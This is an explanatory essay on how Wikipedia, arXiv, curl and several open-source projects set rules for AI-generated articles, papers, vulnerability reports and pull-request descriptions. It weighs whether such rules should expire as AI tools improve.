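English Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits editors from using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, and accept some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions. The guideline warns that even a copyedit can change the meaning of a sentence so that its source no longer supports it.

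Wikipedia's volunteer editors adopted the ban on AI-generated content on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* reports that the vote was 40 to 2. An earlier guideline had prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors had seen that guideline as a placeholder.

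The reasons have a lot to do with reviewers' time. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal "social contract" in which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. It also warns that a model's output may be incompatible with Wikipedia's licence.

Since August 2025, editors have also been able to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, in which an administrator removes a page without the usual discussion. An earlier version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models lists the criterion as covering "LLM-generated pages without human review". To qualify, a page must therefore have been written by a model and not checked by a person. A reference to a book that doesn't exist is good evidence that nobody checked, because anyone who looked for the book would have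 noticed. The paragraph about Sweden would be a much less obvious case, since its source is real.

According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors aren't supposed to reject text just because it sounds like a model, since some people write in a similar style. Under the guideline, they should check whether the text complies with Wikipedia's core content policies and look at the author's recent edits. So when the origin is in doubt, editors largely apply the same standard they apply to everyone else.

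The ban is still a higher bar for AI, because it prohibits an accurate, correctly cited paragraph only if AI wrote it. The best justification is that an unchecked draft saves Wikipedia very little work. If an experienced editor needs three hours to research and write the article with 30 citations, and two and a half to check somebody else's version, even a perfect draft saves her only half an hour. This justification doesn't apply to drafts whose submitters have already checked every source, but Wikipedia bans those too because other editors can't tell them from unchecked drafts without opening the sources.

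### A rule about surveys and position papers

An organization can respond to AI with a rule that doesn't mention it. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. On 31 October 2025, it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles, which survey other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to supply proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject a paper without it, according to The Decoder.

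The Decoder reports that the section had received a flood of such papers, many of them generated with AI, and that volunteer moderators were struggling to keep up. AI was therefore part of the reason for the rule, but the rule applies by type of submission. A survey must pass peer review first, whether someone spent a year writing it by hand or generated it in an afternoon. The rule doesn't apply to a paper that reports a new experiment, even if AI wrote it.

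Singling out these papers makes sense because they usually don't need new results, so a model can produce a plausible one from existing literature. Moderators also only have to check whether a journal or conference has accepted the paper, rather than work out who wrote what.

The rule can delay a paper by months while it goes through peer review, which hurts a position paper about a current dispute more than a survey. It also shifts the checking to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are often volunteers too. If they read an AI-written survey as superficially as a busy moderator would, its false citations end up on arXiv in a paper that has passed peer review.

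### False security reports at curl

Unlike most prose, a bug report makes claims that somebody can test by running the software. Testing them still takes time, as the developers of curl found. curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. In 2019, the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who found security vulnerabilities. By the time the bounty ended, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

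Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and a lead developer, had been complaining about AI-generated reports well before he described in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) how they hurt and exhausted the team. The reports described vulnerabilities that didn't exist, often in convincing detail. In a May 2025 post quoted in Willison (2025), Stenberg announced that reporters would have to state whether they had used AI, and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He added that the project had not received "a single valid security report done with AI help".

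curl's disclosure question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to AI use, according to LWN. Bans didn't work well either, because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from somewhat more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports, as Stenberg explained at the time.

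The reports then improved quickly. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI.

| Period | Volume | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Years before 2025 | – | Somewhat above 15% |
| 2025 | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

The curl project was receiving twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share confirmed as real vulnerabilities was at least three times as high, so real vulnerabilities were being reported at least six times as fast.

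Better AI tools arrived at about the same time as the rewards ended. When asked what curl had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That leaves out the end of the bounty, after which the number of reports fell substantially in February. But the number soon rose above its old level without any rewards, and in an informal poll Stenberg ran, people from more than 25 other projects reported the same trend. Better tools probably explain most of the improvement, though losing the people who only wanted a reward may have helped.

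Some people used AI well even during the worst period. In August 2025, a Google team reported a real vulnerability in curl, apparently found with an AI agent. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath, and the developers merged about 50 fixes from it. A maintainer who judged each AI report by the 2025 average would have ignored some of the most useful reports the project received that year.

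### Good reports are also hard work

Stenberg told readers of his weekly email that by April 2026 a security report was arriving every 20 hours on average. For each report, somebody has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out which versions are affected and write a public notice. In *The pressure*, a post from May, he says that he was spending almost all his time on this and that his wife had become worried about his working hours.

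The developers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency followed, though he acknowledged in August that he couldn't yet know whether attackers had benefited.

In September, an Anthropic employee using OSS Scanner, the company's service for finding vulnerabilities in open-source projects, reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under very specific conditions, a malicious server could use the flaw to run code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release up by two weeks.

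The reports are still exaggerated. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November, of which the maintainers confirmed five (11%). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports described something worth fixing. Three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The confirmation rate was low partly because curl had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

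The curl project raised its bar after AI reports had become good. It now classes more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, and since 26 October reporters have had to submit minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help with them. Both changes apply to every reporter and are meant to keep the workload manageable.

### Should a rule expire when models improve?

Stenberg's statement that curl had never received a valid AI-assisted report was out of date about three months after he made it. A permanent ban on AI-assisted reports based on that statement would now shut out nearly everyone. By autumn 2026, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

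A ban on AI bug reports is harder to defend than a ban on AI code. Refusing a patch leaves the software as it was, but refusing an accurate vulnerability report leaves a flaw that an attacker with the same tools can find. Stenberg makes a similar argument to people who tell him to ignore anything made with AI. He objects to calling accurate reports slop, even if they are much too wordy, and thinks ignoring them would betray curl's users.

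Any rule that exists because models make too many mistakes should have a review date. A project also needs a way to tell whether the mistakes have become rarer, which a complete ban makes difficult because it removes the evidence. curl kept accepting reports and recorded how many were valid, so its maintainers could see the change.

The sample of reports doesn't have to be large. At one report every 20 hours, a project receives about 108 in three months. It would expect about five real vulnerabilities at a confirmation rate of 5%, and about 16 at 15%. That difference is clear enough to justify changing a rule, but a single month's figures, about two compared with five, could easily mislead. A smaller project could pool its figures with other projects or accept a sample of AI-assisted reports for a trial period.

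Some rules don't depend on how good the models are. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg asks for a reproducer that the security team can run. Writing one used to be difficult, and he says it now takes a prompt or two. A rule that relied on reproducers to show effort would therefore already be obsolete. But maintainers can still use a reproducer to check a report's claim, so this requirement never needs to expire.

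### Why some projects accept AI code but not AI prose

In the same guide, Stenberg asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves and explain the problem in a few sentences. He calls this a "reality-check", because people who can't do it don't understand the flaw well enough to report it.

Several projects accept AI-assisted code but require a human to write the documentation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, applies this rule to its software and requires human-written code comments too. EFF considers a complete ban impractical to enforce. Its main worry is that its maintainers end up rewriting code that contributors don't understand. Palaeoverse, which makes software for studying fossils, lets contributors generate code with AI if they say which parts were generated and have reviewed and tested them. A human must still open the pull request, communicate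 with the maintainers and write anything that users will read.

The *AI Contribution Policy* of typescript-eslint, a tool that finds problems in TypeScript code, raises the more practical objection that AI-written PR descriptions tend to restate the code changes almost word for word, so they add nothing. A maintainer reading about the leap-day fix can already see from the code that February now has 29 days in some years. She wants to know why the contributor changed the table of month lengths instead of using the standard library, and a model given only the finished code would have to guess.

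This objection could stop applying, because an agent that worked on the fix from the start may have a record of what it tried and rejected, and could write a better description than many people would. The argument about understanding is different, because the maintainer wants to learn about the contributor as well as the code.

How much a maintainer learns from a good explanation of a PR depends on who could have written it. Suppose half the people who submit PRs understand their own code, and that 90% of those who understand it and 20% of those who don't can write a good explanation by hand. Then 82% of the good explanations come from people who understand their code. If everybody uses a model and 90% of both groups submit a good explanation, the figure drops to 50%, and the maintainer can't use the explanation to judge whether the contributor understands the code.

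A rule requiring human-written text makes a good explanation evidence of understanding again only if people follow it. If half of those who don't understand their code secretly use a model anyway, the rule is better than nothing, but a maintainer who trusted every good explanation would be right only 62% of the time.

Where contributors are supposed to write for themselves, a short, clumsy description may be a better sign than a polished one.

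### The second-language objection

Clumsy writing can also come from someone who understands the code well but isn't fluent in English. If a maintainer assumes that a poor explanation means poor understanding, a rule against AI text hurts this contributor most. She may spend ten minutes fixing the leap-day bug and an hour describing it, or decide not to send the fix at all. typescript-eslint's policy only asks people to avoid AI-generated text, but it makes no exception for translation.

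Other projects have tried to accommodate contributors who aren't writing in their native language. LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write their own PR descriptions but lets them use tools for translation or copy-editing. Linebender, which develops graphics software, accepts translations if the contributor discloses them. *Generative AI*, the policy of the web project template Cookiecutter Django, lists help with writing comments, "especially in a non-native language", among its acceptable uses. But the project asks people not to paste in generated text, and suggests that if they don't want to read a model's output carefully, nobody else will either.

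These exceptions seem right, because the maintainer needs the contributor's reasoning but doesn't need her to write the English herself. If a contributor writes in Portuguese that she kept the old date format because other programs rely on it, a model's translation is equally good evidence that she understands her change.

It is hard to tell a model's translation of a contributor's words from text the model made up. A contributor can make this easier by including her original words below the translation, which takes almost no effort. Somebody could generate the original too, so it isn't proof. But a maintainer who suspects a bad translation can check it against the original, and another contributor who speaks the language can answer directly.

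A maintainer can also judge descriptions by their content and ignore how well they read. Two plain sentences that say what the contributor tested and what she is unsure about are more useful than a fluent page that repeats the code. Judging this way is fairer to people writing in a second language, and it works even if the project allows AI text. ESLint, another tool for finding problems in code, lets people use AI to generate issues and PRs if they disclose it and take responsibility for the content.

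The case for human-written documentation is weaker than the case for human-written PR descriptions. Users who look up the date function care whether the page is correct, not whether its author understood the function. If the bad leap-day fix were merged, a page saying that the function rejects impossible dates would be wrong no matter who wrote it. A maintainer could ask every contributor to include examples that CI can run, such as one showing that 31 April produces an error. That example would fail as soon as the function started turning 31 April into 30 April.
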